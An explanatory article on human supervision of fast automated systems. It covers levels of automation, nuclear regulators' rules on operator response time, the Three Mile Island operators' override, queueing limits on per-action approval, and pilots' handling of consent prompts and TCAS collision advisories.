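# Human oversight of machine-speed automated decisions: from approving each action to monitoring exceptions

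## How people came to supervise automation instead of approving each step

Human oversight of automated decisions means keeping a person responsible for a machine that senses, decides and acts. That person can approve each action before it happens, or watch the machine run and step in when something goes wrong. Aviation, the process industries and nuclear power have decades of experience with both. In all three, people now watch automation take many of the steps they used to perform or approve. Some of those steps came too fast or too often for anyone to approve, and others required too much labour.

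Computerised procedures in nuclear control rooms show the difference between per-action approval and exception monitoring. The software holds the instructions that operators used to read from paper, and it can carry out some of them. Choi and Kim (2026), in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, describe a version with per-action approval, in which the software stops before every block of actions and waits for the operator to press an "Execute" button. In their most automated version, which relies on exception monitoring, the software picks the procedure, works through it and closes it while the operator watches and may interrupt if something looks abnormal. An intermediate design gives the operator a veto window, in which the software announces its next action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it within a fixed time.

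Engineers call the person's job in all of these designs supervisory control, by analogy with an office manager who gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US workshop, gives a strict definition in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop. To close the loop, the computer reads its sensors, moves a valve or a rudder, then reads the sensors again and corrects. A looser definition also includes computers that only condense data for display or expand a short command into detailed ones. Systems that meet the strict definition are hard to oversee because they can act on new information with only a general authorisation.

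The supervisor is the person who oversees the automation, such as a pilot, plant operator or security analyst. The automatic controller is the machine that decides and acts. Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. A lift attendant did a simple version of this work, pressing "door open" if a passenger was about to step in as the doors closed automatically. The attendant had only one door to watch, but the supervisor of a refinery or an airliner cannot follow every event at once, so someone has to decide in advance which events to bring to the supervisor's attention.

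### The exception principle

The idea of reviewing exceptions instead of approving everything is older than computers. In *Shop Management*, the American engineer Frederick Taylor (1911) described the head of a big firm who sits behind "an ocean of letters and reports" and initials every one, believing that this keeps him in touch. Under Taylor's "exception principle", the manager would instead receive only condensed, comparative reports. An assistant would go through these first and mark whatever departed from past averages or standards, whether unusually good or unusually bad. Taylor still wanted the summaries to cover every element of the business, so that the manager could get a full view of progress in a few minutes' reading.

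In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods trace management by exception from Taylor and his contemporaries to the mid-1970s, when researchers on supervisory control applied it to human–machine systems. The computer would take over the assistant's work of sifting data and flagging exceptions, without interrupting the supervisor as long as things went to plan.

In process plants, the change was visible in the control-room equipment. Older control rooms had a large wall panel of individual instruments. *Concurrent Overview and Detail Display System Having Process Control Capabilities* (Dallimonti, 1977), a Honeywell patent, describes a three-screen desk console designed to replace it. On the centre screen, a solid horizontal line represents the desired values of a group of variables, vertical strokes show how far each measurement has drifted, and broken lines mark the alarm limits.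 An operator can check hundreds of measurements this way very quickly. A switch beside each group brings up its details on the right-hand screen while the overview stays in place, and the left-hand screen shows alarms whether or not the operator has noticed a problem. *Three decades of DCS technology* (McMahon, 2005) dates the first installations of Honeywell's TDC-2000 control system to 1975, at sites including Exxon's refinery in Sarnia, Ontario. Early experience elsewhere was mixed. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the automation was doing. Unsure how their own corrections would interact with the machine's, they frequently let trouble escalate.

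Automation first removed people from flight decks and then changed the job of those who stayed. Better radios replaced the radio operator, automated navigation replaced the navigator, and later systems let two pilots do the work of three. By 1991, according to the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a flight management computer could conduct an entire flight from its programmed instructions, and crews could go for long periods with very little to do. Billings observed that such aircraft were often easier to control than to manage, since a change of plan meant typing letters and numbers into the computer. US accident rates had stayed level or fallen, but a new class of accident had appeared that seemed to arise from the interaction between crew and automation. Warning devices that designers had meant as a second line of defence had in practice become the first.

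Reactor control rooms automated the most urgent decisions early but left much of the routine work manual. They have long relied on the automatic trip, a protective action, such as shutting down the reactor, that starts without human approval when a measurement crosses a limit. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described electronic safeguards that fired in extreme conditions, with operators taking the follow-up actions and managing milder failures entirely themselves. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) explain in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* that such arrangements exist because people cannot reliably perform some actions in the time available. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) found that the control rooms of existing US plants were still highly analogue and physically and mentally demanding to run. For its newer design, however, the American company NuScale has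 regulatory approval for three operators to run up to twelve reactors from one room, which leaves little scope for a person to approve each step on each reactor.

### Scales of automation

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the best-known scale of these arrangements in the 1970s. The table condenses the version in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control.

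| Level | What the computer does | What the person has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The whole task |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a short list, then a single suggestion | The choice and the action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person agrees | Per-action approval |
| 6 | Waits a fixed time, then acts | A veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Notice after the fact |
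| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Notice on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own program calls for it | Notice at the program's discretion |
| 10 | Acts on its own and ignores the person | Nothing |

The step from level 6 to level 7 is larger than it looks because at level 7, as the National Research Council points out, the computer informs the operator, who cannot influence the decision. Exception monitoring is close to this level because the automation acts first, but it also requires that the supervisor be able to interrupt, redirect or take over. The scale does not record whether the supervisor can do so, so a system with a working stop button and one with only a log can both count as level 7.

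Billings's scheme for aircraft runs from direct manual control to autonomous operation, and two of the terms in between, management by consent and management by exception, have spread most widely. Under management by consent, the automation pursues the goals it has been given but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The first example Billings knew of was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Requiring consent keeps pilots aware of what the aircraft is about to do, but Billings worried that the consent would become perfunctory, a concern experimenters later tested on airline pilots. Under management by exception, the automation performs every action the flight requires unless the pilot objects.

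O'Hara and colleagues adapted this scheme for people who review reactor designs. The first of their five levels is manual operation. In shared operation, the automation does part of a task and operators do the rest. In operation by consent, the automation acts when directed by operators, who monitor it closely and approve its actions. In operation by exception, it performs all tasks until specified circumstances arise, and operators must then approve the critical decisions. In autonomous operation, it does everything, while operators monitor it and provide backup where necessary, feasible and permitted. A system can move between levels. For example, a computerised procedure that normally runs a sequence of steps and then stops can switch to shared operation when operators want to control each transition. The scale is now part of the US regulator's standard guidance for such reviews, *Human-System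 Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020).

The meaning of "by exception" has changed in the course of this borrowing. In Billings's usage, the pilot has to notice a problem and object. In the nuclear version, the automation stops and prompts the operator, so designers have to anticipate when it should do so. Choi and Kim use the same term for the veto window, in which an operator's silence counts as agreement. A reader who learns only that a system "operates by exception" therefore can't tell whether a bad action would go through if the supervisor weren't paying attention.

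A more serious problem with a single scale is that it gives one number to several different activities. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides these into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. A designer can set the degree of automation separately for each stage, so a single rating can misdescribe part of a system. For example, a ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when the aircraft is too close to terrain, senses and analyses without human help but leaves the avoiding manoeuvre entirely to the crew. A reactor trip system may use a much simpler analysis, comparing a measurement with a limit, but it shuts the reactor down automatically.

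The four stages also show a weakness in per-action approval. If the automatic controller has gathered the evidence, filtered it and reduced it to one recommendation, the person who presses "Execute" controls only the last stage. Their approval is a useful check only to the extent that they can see the earlier stages independently, and they may see very little of them.

These schemes are safer to use as a vocabulary for stating who may do what than as a guide to which level works best, because none of them is a theory of how well people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the control of complex industrial processes, report that such models have been of little use in predicting performance there.

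### Anomalies and exceptions

A supervisor who no longer approves each step needs some basis for intervening, and Sheridan's levels do not provide one. Dekker and Woods attribute part of the difficulty to engineers confusing two different things that they called exceptions. They drew the distinction while studying "free flight", a 1990s proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from one another, with air traffic controllers intervening only in exceptional situations.

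Suppose a computer predicts that two converging aircraft will pass too close to each other. This is an anomaly, behaviour of the monitored process that departs from what is expected. It is also an exception if the people or machines handling it are not handling it well or may soon be unable to. If the crews have seen each other and one is already turning away, the air traffic controller has no need to take over, and a new instruction might disrupt a solution under way. If neither crew has reacted, or if their reactions will soon leave them no room to manoeuvre, the controller faces an exception.

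A threshold can detect an anomaly in something measurable, such as the distance between aircraft or the temperature of a vessel. An exception is harder to detect because it depends on both what is happening and what others are doing about it. Dekker and Woods complain that developers avoid this difficulty by fixing trigger values in advance and treating every crossing as a call for the supervisor. The overview screen on the Honeywell console displays anomalies in this sense. When a temperature is beyond its limit, the automatic controller may already be bringing it back, or may have failed to do so for ten minutes, and the two cases require completely different human responses. A supervisor therefore needs to see what the automatic controller is doing as well as the state of the process. In the research that Dekker and Woods review, effective supervisors looked for information about the process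 and about how others were managing it, rather than waiting for reports.

### The loop metaphor

Public discussion of these arrangements tends to use two phrases. A "human in the loop" is usually someone whose input the automation needs before it can complete a decision, which roughly corresponds to approving each action. A "human on the loop" can intervene but does not have to, which roughly corresponds to monitoring exceptions. Neither phrase is a very good fit for a veto window, in which the automation acts unless a person stops it within a set time.

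Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people should use the "human in the loop" metaphor far more sparingly. The title is modelled on "greenwashing", and they argue that mentioning a human in the loop reassures the public without disclosing what that person can do. They distinguish two meanings of the phrase. Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting any action in return. In a control loop, instructions go back to the machinery and change what it does. Using one phrase for both can make a person who only receives notices seem like a safeguard.

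Wilson and colleagues also hold that most deployed decision systems contain no loop, because the outcome does not routinely flow back to where the information came from. That objection is weaker for a reactor or an aircraft, where sensors register the effect of every action, and they accept Sheridan's drawing of a remotely supervised machine as a real loop. Their complaint about hidden authority applies to such systems too. An A320 pilot is in the loop by any definition, but cannot bank the aircraft beyond a set angle without switching off part of the flight control computers or flying too slowly for the protection to work.

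Involving a person does not guarantee a better decision. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and performance dropped where the AI alone was better than the person. An organisation therefore has to demonstrate the benefit of a human check rather than assume it, though there may be reasons other than average accuracy to give someone the power to stop a machine.

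Wilson and colleagues would replace the metaphor with questions about who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. For the reactor operator with a veto window, the answers would include how long the window lasts, what the screen shows during that time, and whether a rejection cancels the action or only postpones it.

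## Work out whether a person can decide in time

Anyone setting up human oversight first has to find out whether a person could make the decision at all. The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment when action comes too late. Within it, the supervisor has to notice the sign, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out. Some time should remain at the end, because any of these estimates may be wrong:

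detection + diagnosis + decision + execution + margin ≤ time budget

The estimate of the time needed has to include how long the equipment takes to work, as well as how long people take to respond. If a pump takes five minutes to restore cooling, the operator must start it at least five minutes before damage would begin. When the time needed exceeds the time available, per-action approval doesn't protect against the damage. The organisation then has to automate the action or change the process so that trouble develops more slowly.

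Nuclear regulators have worked out this test in detail. During a fire, operators may have to leave the control room and work valves and breakers by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), written for reviewers of such plans, defines an action as feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available. The action is reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions, so one success in three attempts would show only that it is feasible. Execution includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place and checking that the action worked.

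To decide how large the margin should be, the NRC assembled a panel of experts in 2004. One exercise involved two operators realigning a cooling system during a fire, a job that took 24 minutes in a hypothetical rehearsal. The experts added time for things a rehearsal would miss, such as smoke, water on the floor and differences between people. Most of their totals were 25% to 100% longer than the rehearsal. After considering a harder scenario, they settled on allowing at least twice the rehearsed time. That figure is a judgement about one kind of job, but the reasoning applies wherever people rehearse under easier conditions than they will face.

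### The 30-minute rule

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) begins with a fixed period in which a nuclear plant should stay safe without human action. Its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), explains two principles. Under ESS.8, protection against faults that develop within about 30 minutes should start automatically and then need no human help. Under ESS.9, if people must eventually support a safety system, its designers have to show that it can run unaided for long enough, perhaps by providing a tank with enough cooling water that nobody has to act early on.

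Suppose a crew would need 12 minutes after the alarm to detect and diagnose a fault and plan a response, then 6 minutes to carry it out. ONR gives credit for the action only from minute 30, so the designer has to assume that the crew finish at minute 36. The plan passes if starting the safety system as late as minute 45, for example, would still make the plant safe. If the last useful moment were minute 25, the plan would fail, even though the crew would probably have finished by minute 18. If they needed 40 minutes to diagnose the fault, credit would begin at minute 40.

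ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The premise is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, facing many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. A fixed period forces designers to build systems that can cope without operators for that long. Another industry could reasonably borrow this argument but would need its own reasons for choosing 30 minutes.

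During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety function before the automation does, or step in if a safety system fails to work properly. But they should not be able to disable or weaken a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has a similar rule for existing reactors, but it starts the clock at the event that causes the trouble. To model operators' responses, ONR starts the clock when the plant alerts them. The two moments are often close together, but if a slow leak took 20 minutes to set off an alarm, a crew would have 10 minutes left under WENRA's rule and 30 under ONR's. WENRA accepts earlier operator actions if the plant justifies them and crews regularly practise the procedures on a full-scope simulator.

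The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) design standard requires automatic action wherever a prompt and reliable response is necessary, but does not specify a time. Its guidance on safety analysis suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for work elsewhere in the plant. ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure as a rule. When the control room directs work elsewhere in the plant, ONR wants analysts to allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis and then add the time for passing on instructions, travelling and acting, which could bring the total to more than an hour.

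ONR's rule applies to "design basis" faults, the accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. For more severe accidents, and for calculations of overall risk, analysts may use realistic estimates of how quickly operators act. But ONR tells inspectors to treat claims of early action in severe accidents with considerable caution, since operators have met such events only in exercises. Companies running older plants that do not comply can argue their case individually, but they must explain why automation is not reasonably practicable.

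Some jobs are also simple enough for a faster response. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already at the controls, faces only a few obvious faults and always responds by stopping the crane. ONR may accept a shorter time when the signal is unambiguous, the person has little to decide and nothing else to attend to, the equipment is at hand and the result is immediately visible. Supervisors of automation seldom have all of these conditions. An approver who must judge whether the automatic controller's diagnosis is correct has a much harder task than the crane driver, even if both finish by pressing one button.

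### The American search for a time limit

In the United States, whether to set a comparable time limit remained undecided for 22 years. Designers had long used a "ten-minute rule", under which a plant could not depend on operators in the first ten minutes of an accident. Bott and Haas report in *Safety Related Operator Action* that the rule had no written basis and that designers often used other figures. When the American Nuclear Society drafted a standard based on the rule in 1973, the regulator at the time voted against the draft and suggested much longer margins, such as an hour. The drafting group recognised that it lacked the data to justify any particular value.

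In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) tested 24 crews from three utilities on ten simulator malfunctions. By then the draft standard set minimum times of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, with more time for rarer and more severe events. The researchers compared these minimums with the time by which 95 per cent of crews were expected to take a first correct action. That time was within the minimum for eight of the malfunctions and exceeded it by 22 and 87 seconds for the other two.

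The severity of an event was a poor guide to how long crews needed. Fuel damage, the most severe event in the set, had a 95 per cent time of 22 seconds against an allowance of 20 minutes. For a leaking condenser tube, in the mildest class, the time was 322 seconds against an allowance of 300, because crews had to check several instruments to find which condenser was leaking. Beare and colleagues concluded that clear indications and simple responses explained the fast times better than severity did. Response times also varied greatly between crews facing the same problem. When a controller for the reactor's water supply failed, one crew took over within four seconds, before the alarm sounded, while eight others were too late to prevent an automatic shutdown.

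Each of these times is for the first correct action by anyone in a crew of three or four, so a supervisor working alone might well be slower. The draft standard also covered only correct actions. In Beare and colleagues' limited data on omitted steps, the error rate was above 5 per cent.

The NRC had opened its own review in 1978 to decide whether plants should automate some of the safety actions that operators were performing. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, staff ranked the question in 1982 using assumed failure rates:

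| Who acts | Assumed failures per demand |
|---|---|
| Automatic safety controls | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Trained operators, under short-term stress | About 1 in 100 |
| Trained operators, later and under less stress | About 1 in 1,000 |

The hundredfold gap between the first two rows is worth quoting, but it comes from round numbers that staff chose to help them set priorities, not from measurements. Staff estimated a cost of $72 million across 143 plants, gave the question medium priority and warned that a closer analysis could raise or lower the cost–benefit score by a factor of ten to a hundred. A failure rate per demand also leaves out the times when automation acts when nothing is wrong. In industries where an unnecessary action is expensive, counting those times could change the answer.

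In 1995, the NRC's staff proposed to resolve the issue by endorsing ANS-58.8, the standard that had grown out of the 1973 draft. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, objected because it could not review the standard's technical basis. According to the ACRS's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), staff then argued that later reforms had dealt with the concern. Operators now trained on simulators of their own plants, emergency procedures started from symptoms and didn't require a diagnosis first, and every plant had examined its own accident risks. The committee agreed, and the NRC closed the review in 2000 without new requirements. The NRC had relied on making operators faster and more reliable, whereas ONR's rule gives them more time.

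ANS-58.8 nevertheless became a common benchmark. It divides a response into indication, diagnosis and manipulation, and allows at least a minute for each separate manipulation. It also lets operators perform a safety action only if a single error in one manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements, a condition quoted in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). An action can therefore fit within the time available and still be unsuitable for a person. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), also covers how plants should validate and keep track of their time requirements.

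The NRC issued the 1997 notice because a growing number of plants had replaced automatic equipment with operators, or changed the time operators had to act, without enough thought about human performance. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, a revised procedure gave operators 11.3 minutes to switch the source of emergency cooling water after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that they could do this in time in the most difficult case, when one valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the trials had left out the extra steps operators would need to take. Operators are most likely to have to act manually when automation has just failed, so trials in which everything else works give the wrong estimate of how long they need.

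The NRC (2016) now tells reviewers to look for simulator tests with every crew at an operating plant. Each crew's time, plus a margin, must be shorter than the time available, so a good average is not enough if one crew is too slow. If no manual strategy succeeds, the plant should consider automation. American plants have still relied on some quick human actions. An industry paper with NRC staff comments (2008) lists several that operators must take in less than 15 minutes, including shutting down the reactor by hand in certain events where the automatic trip has failed. In their comments on these figures, the staff repeatedly asked whether the minutes were counted from the event or from the first indication of it.

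### Operators overriding automation at Three Mile Island

A safety system that starts in time can still fail to protect a plant if someone turns it down. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds later. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed.

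About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting water. Within another three minutes, an operator had shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and the crew had learned in training to avoid filling the system completely. But steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressuriser while the total amount of water fell. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that full injection would have prevented damage to the core even with the valve stuck open.

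This is strong evidence for ONR's rule against negating a correct safety action. The time test would not have exposed the problem, because the injection system did not need a human decision to start. It started in time, and the operators then reversed its action because they had misdiagnosed the situation.

It is much weaker evidence for keeping people away from the controls. The automatic pumps could replace the lost water, but they could not close the leaking valve. People stopped the leak after 2 hours and 22 minutes by shutting a backup valve. Locking operators out of the injection controls would also be dangerous if the protection signal were wrong, because they could not stop injection that wasn't needed. The industry paper on which the NRC commented describes emergency injection starting by mistake while the reactor is running. Operators may then have less than ten minutes to stop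 it, or make another relief valve available, before water flows through a safety valve and causes it to stick open. The crew at Three Mile Island were trying to avoid a real hazard, but they were in a different kind of accident.

More time would not have been enough either. The crew did not recognise the open valve for more than two hours, over four times ONR's 30 minutes. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and one operator later said that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. In a review of the accident, *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, Hanauer (1982) lists eight human errors, three of them from before it began. He endorses an NRC inquiry's finding that the operators' mistakes came largely from things outside their control, including inadequate training, poor procedures and misleading instruments. An estimate of diagnosis time therefore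 has to use the displays and training that supervisors will actually have. A single accident also cannot show how often operators rescue a plant from faulty automation, which matters when deciding how freely to permit overrides.

### When requests have to queue

So far, the test has assumed that the supervisor is free when the problem appears. If one person approves a stream of actions, a request may have to wait behind others, and its time budget keeps running while it waits. The simplest model in queueing theory gives a rough idea of the delay. With one approver and random arrivals:

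mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

An approver who takes an average of one minute per decision can handle 60 requests an hour. At 40 requests an hour, each request takes an average of 3 minutes, including both the wait and the decision. At 55 an hour, each takes an average of 12 minutes. The number of requests has risen by less than 40 per cent, but the average time has quadrupled, even though the approver is still idle for five minutes in every hour. At 60 requests an hour or more, the expected delay grows without limit.

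Many requests can also miss their deadline even when the mean time is within it. In the same model, if the approver takes requests in order of arrival, the share that take longer than a time *t* is e^(−(service rate − arrival rate) × *t*). The last column of the table shows this share for a time budget of ten minutes.

| Requests per hour | Approver busy | Mean time in the system | Requests taking over 10 minutes |
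|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 3 minutes | 4% |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes | 43% |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes | 72% |

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that the queue has had time to settle into its long-run pattern. It also assumes that decision times follow an exponential distribution, with many short decisions and a few very long ones, that the approver never takes a break, and that no request is withdrawn or jumps the queue. Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. For example, if every decision took exactly one minute, the mean times at 40 and 55 requests an hour would fall to 2 and 6.5 minutes. Assuming independent arrivals is usually too optimistic, since one fault can produce dozens of requests together. The hourly average may then look manageable even though nobody could keep up for ten minutes of that hour.

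At 55 requests an hour, adding a second approver to the same queue would cut the mean time from 12 minutes to about 1.3, if either person could handle any request. An organisation that fails the volume test but passes the time test for a single decision should therefore compare the cost of more staff with the risks of removing approval.

The formula treats the service rate as fixed, but a person facing a long queue can raise it by checking less. This reduces the calculated delay but makes the approvals less meaningful, which was Billings's worry about perfunctory consent. The NRC warns that a heavy workload can delay a task until it is too late or cause people to miss it, and that even a crew who finish on time may be unable to handle a further complication. Anyone measuring an approver's capacity should time decisions in which the person has examined the evidence, including some in which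 the right answer was to refuse.

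## Choose approval, veto or free action for each kind of decision

A person's approval may add nothing even when there is enough time to give it. The choice between per-action approval, a veto window and exception monitoring depends largely on what should happen when nobody responds. Only per-action approval holds the action back, so an organisation has to decide, for each kind of action, whether acting without a check or failing to act would do more harm.

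### Pilots' preference for approval

Researchers surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent and gave control as their main reason. Their preferences moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. These considerations can conflict in an emergency, when the task may be most critical just as the pilot has least time for it.

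The wish for control is understandable, since 78.2 per cent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them. Substantial numbers also said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. These answers may partly reflect what "overriding" means. Wesley Olson, a US Air Force officer who studied cockpit automation, reports in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001) that more than three quarters of the override problems pilots described involved reprogramming the automation, not taking manual control. He points out that this difficulty limits a pilot's authority even when nothing physically prevents an override. An approver can face the same problem. Rejecting a bad proposal may take one button, but someone still has to work out a better action and enter it before the time budget runs out.

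### Approving the wrong action

The survey recorded what pilots wanted, but not how well they used the power to refuse. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight descents while responding to clearances, the instructions air traffic control gives to aircraft. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to stop or correct the automation. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed.

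The conflicts were of two kinds, which Olson and Sarter had defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, as when it calls for a descent to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance makes sense, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected way. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

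Olson gives an example from the Boeing 757. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight management computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent profile. But if air traffic controllers have only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, they still expect the pilot to respect the old limits. Pilots often fail to notice that the computer has deleted these limits, since they only asked it to change the runway.

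Pilots of highly automated aircraft miss it because they tend to check the indications they expect to change, and an unexpected extra action gives them no reason to look elsewhere. In a simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A log of such a flight would still show that the pilot had consulted the relevant page before letting the action proceed.

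Making approval more convenient can also make it less informed. One system in Olson's research loaded clearances directly into the aircraft's computers, so pilots didn't have to type them. Pilots using it knew less about the state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice an impossible instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to intervene or tried to fix the wrong thing, such as an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

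The evidence is mixed on whether more scepticism would help. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, but low trust in the automation also went with poor detection. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation mishandled a clearance. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it.

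A second approver may add less protection than the organisation expects. Olson cites research in which the other pilot caught relatively few errors because both had a similar picture of the situation. He recommends drawing on people elsewhere in the system, such as air traffic controllers and dispatchers, who are more likely to have different information.

Olson and Sarter planted a conflict in every descent, so their pilots met problems far more often than they would on ordinary flights. People who rarely see a bad proposal may well be worse at spotting one. But the study tested particular displays on one type of aircraft, and Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback for much of the difficulty. A clearer display could make the same approval more useful, but it would need to show everything the automation is about to change, including changes the pilot did not request.

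### When the machine decides and the pilot flies

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. According to the FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), its first warning, a traffic advisory, comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. This prepares the crew and helps them look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which gives the pilot a vertical manoeuvre to fly, such as climbing, descending or levelling off.

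TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, reverses the roles of per-action approval: the machine decides and the pilot normally carries out the decision. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it contradicts an instruction from air traffic control, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must deviate from their clearance no further than necessary and return to it promptly once the conflict is over. Controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The rules establish in advance who has authority because nobody could settle that in the few seconds available.

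In the standard model, a pilot begins responding within five seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g. An aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, so the full response takes 8.1 seconds. If the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when the pilot receives an advisory to descend, the response takes about 11.2 seconds.

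These few seconds greatly affect measured compliance. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, analysed 1,176 advisories from a year of radar recordings over central and western Europe. They judged the responses in two ways. One compared the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed requirement, and the other allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's limited acceleration. The table combines their results with figures for opposite manoeuvres from an online summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

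| Time after advisory | Method | Followed correctly | Flown in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Fixed requirement | 38% | 34% |
| 8 seconds | Allows for reaction and acceleration | 55% | 1% |
| 12 seconds | Fixed requirement | 55% | 17% |
| 12 seconds | Allows for reaction and acceleration | 54% | 1% |

A third of pilots were flying towards the danger after eight seconds by the first method, but almost none were by the second. Michalski and Drozdowski think the fixed requirement probably overcounts opposite responses. An aircraft that was climbing when its pilot received an order to descend may still be climbing shortly afterwards, even if the pilot has reacted correctly.

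Even by the more generous method, nearly half of the responses fell short of the standard. About 31 per cent were in the right direction after eight seconds but too weak. Compliance with advisories to climb or descend was at most 33 per cent by either method, although other radar analyses have produced estimates between 41 and 59 per cent. The radar system updated only every four seconds, which made the timing less precise, and the researchers did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. They found that following the advisory increased the vertical distance between the aircraft.

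Some pilots disregard advisories on purpose. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. Their summary, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, reports that pilots had not followed 15 per cent of advisories, most often (in 45 per cent of cases) because they could see the other aircraft. US rules let crews disregard an advisory if they have definitely identified the aircraft that triggered it and can stay safely clear of it, or if they believe that complying would be dangerous. Non-compliance therefore includes some deliberate judgements as well as slow or mistaken responses, and radar data alone cannot distinguish between them.

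Pilots can also lose this protection without realising it. In a 14-day sample, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 flights, or 0.6 per cent, with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The display still shows surrounding traffic, so a crew could easily assume that the system would also tell them how to avoid it.

### Letting the automation act and hand back control

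If pilots are supposed to follow a collision-avoidance instruction within five seconds, the autopilot could follow it for them. Airbus has built this into some of its aircraft, explaining that crews sometimes fail to comply or manoeuvre too weakly or too strongly. Pilots can leave the autopilot on to follow the instruction, or fly the manoeuvre by hand with guidance on the display. By September 2021, about a third of A330s and a slightly smaller share of the A320 family were operating with the system, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

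The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* records that automatic responses cut the delay to no more than four seconds in a 2011 trial in Toulouse. That is only a second faster than the standard model assumes for a pilot. The larger benefit is probably consistency, since the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* notes that pilots often depart from the response TCAS relies on. The autopilot does not make the advisory more accurate, so if TCAS chooses the wrong manoeuvre, the aircraft will perform that more reliably too.

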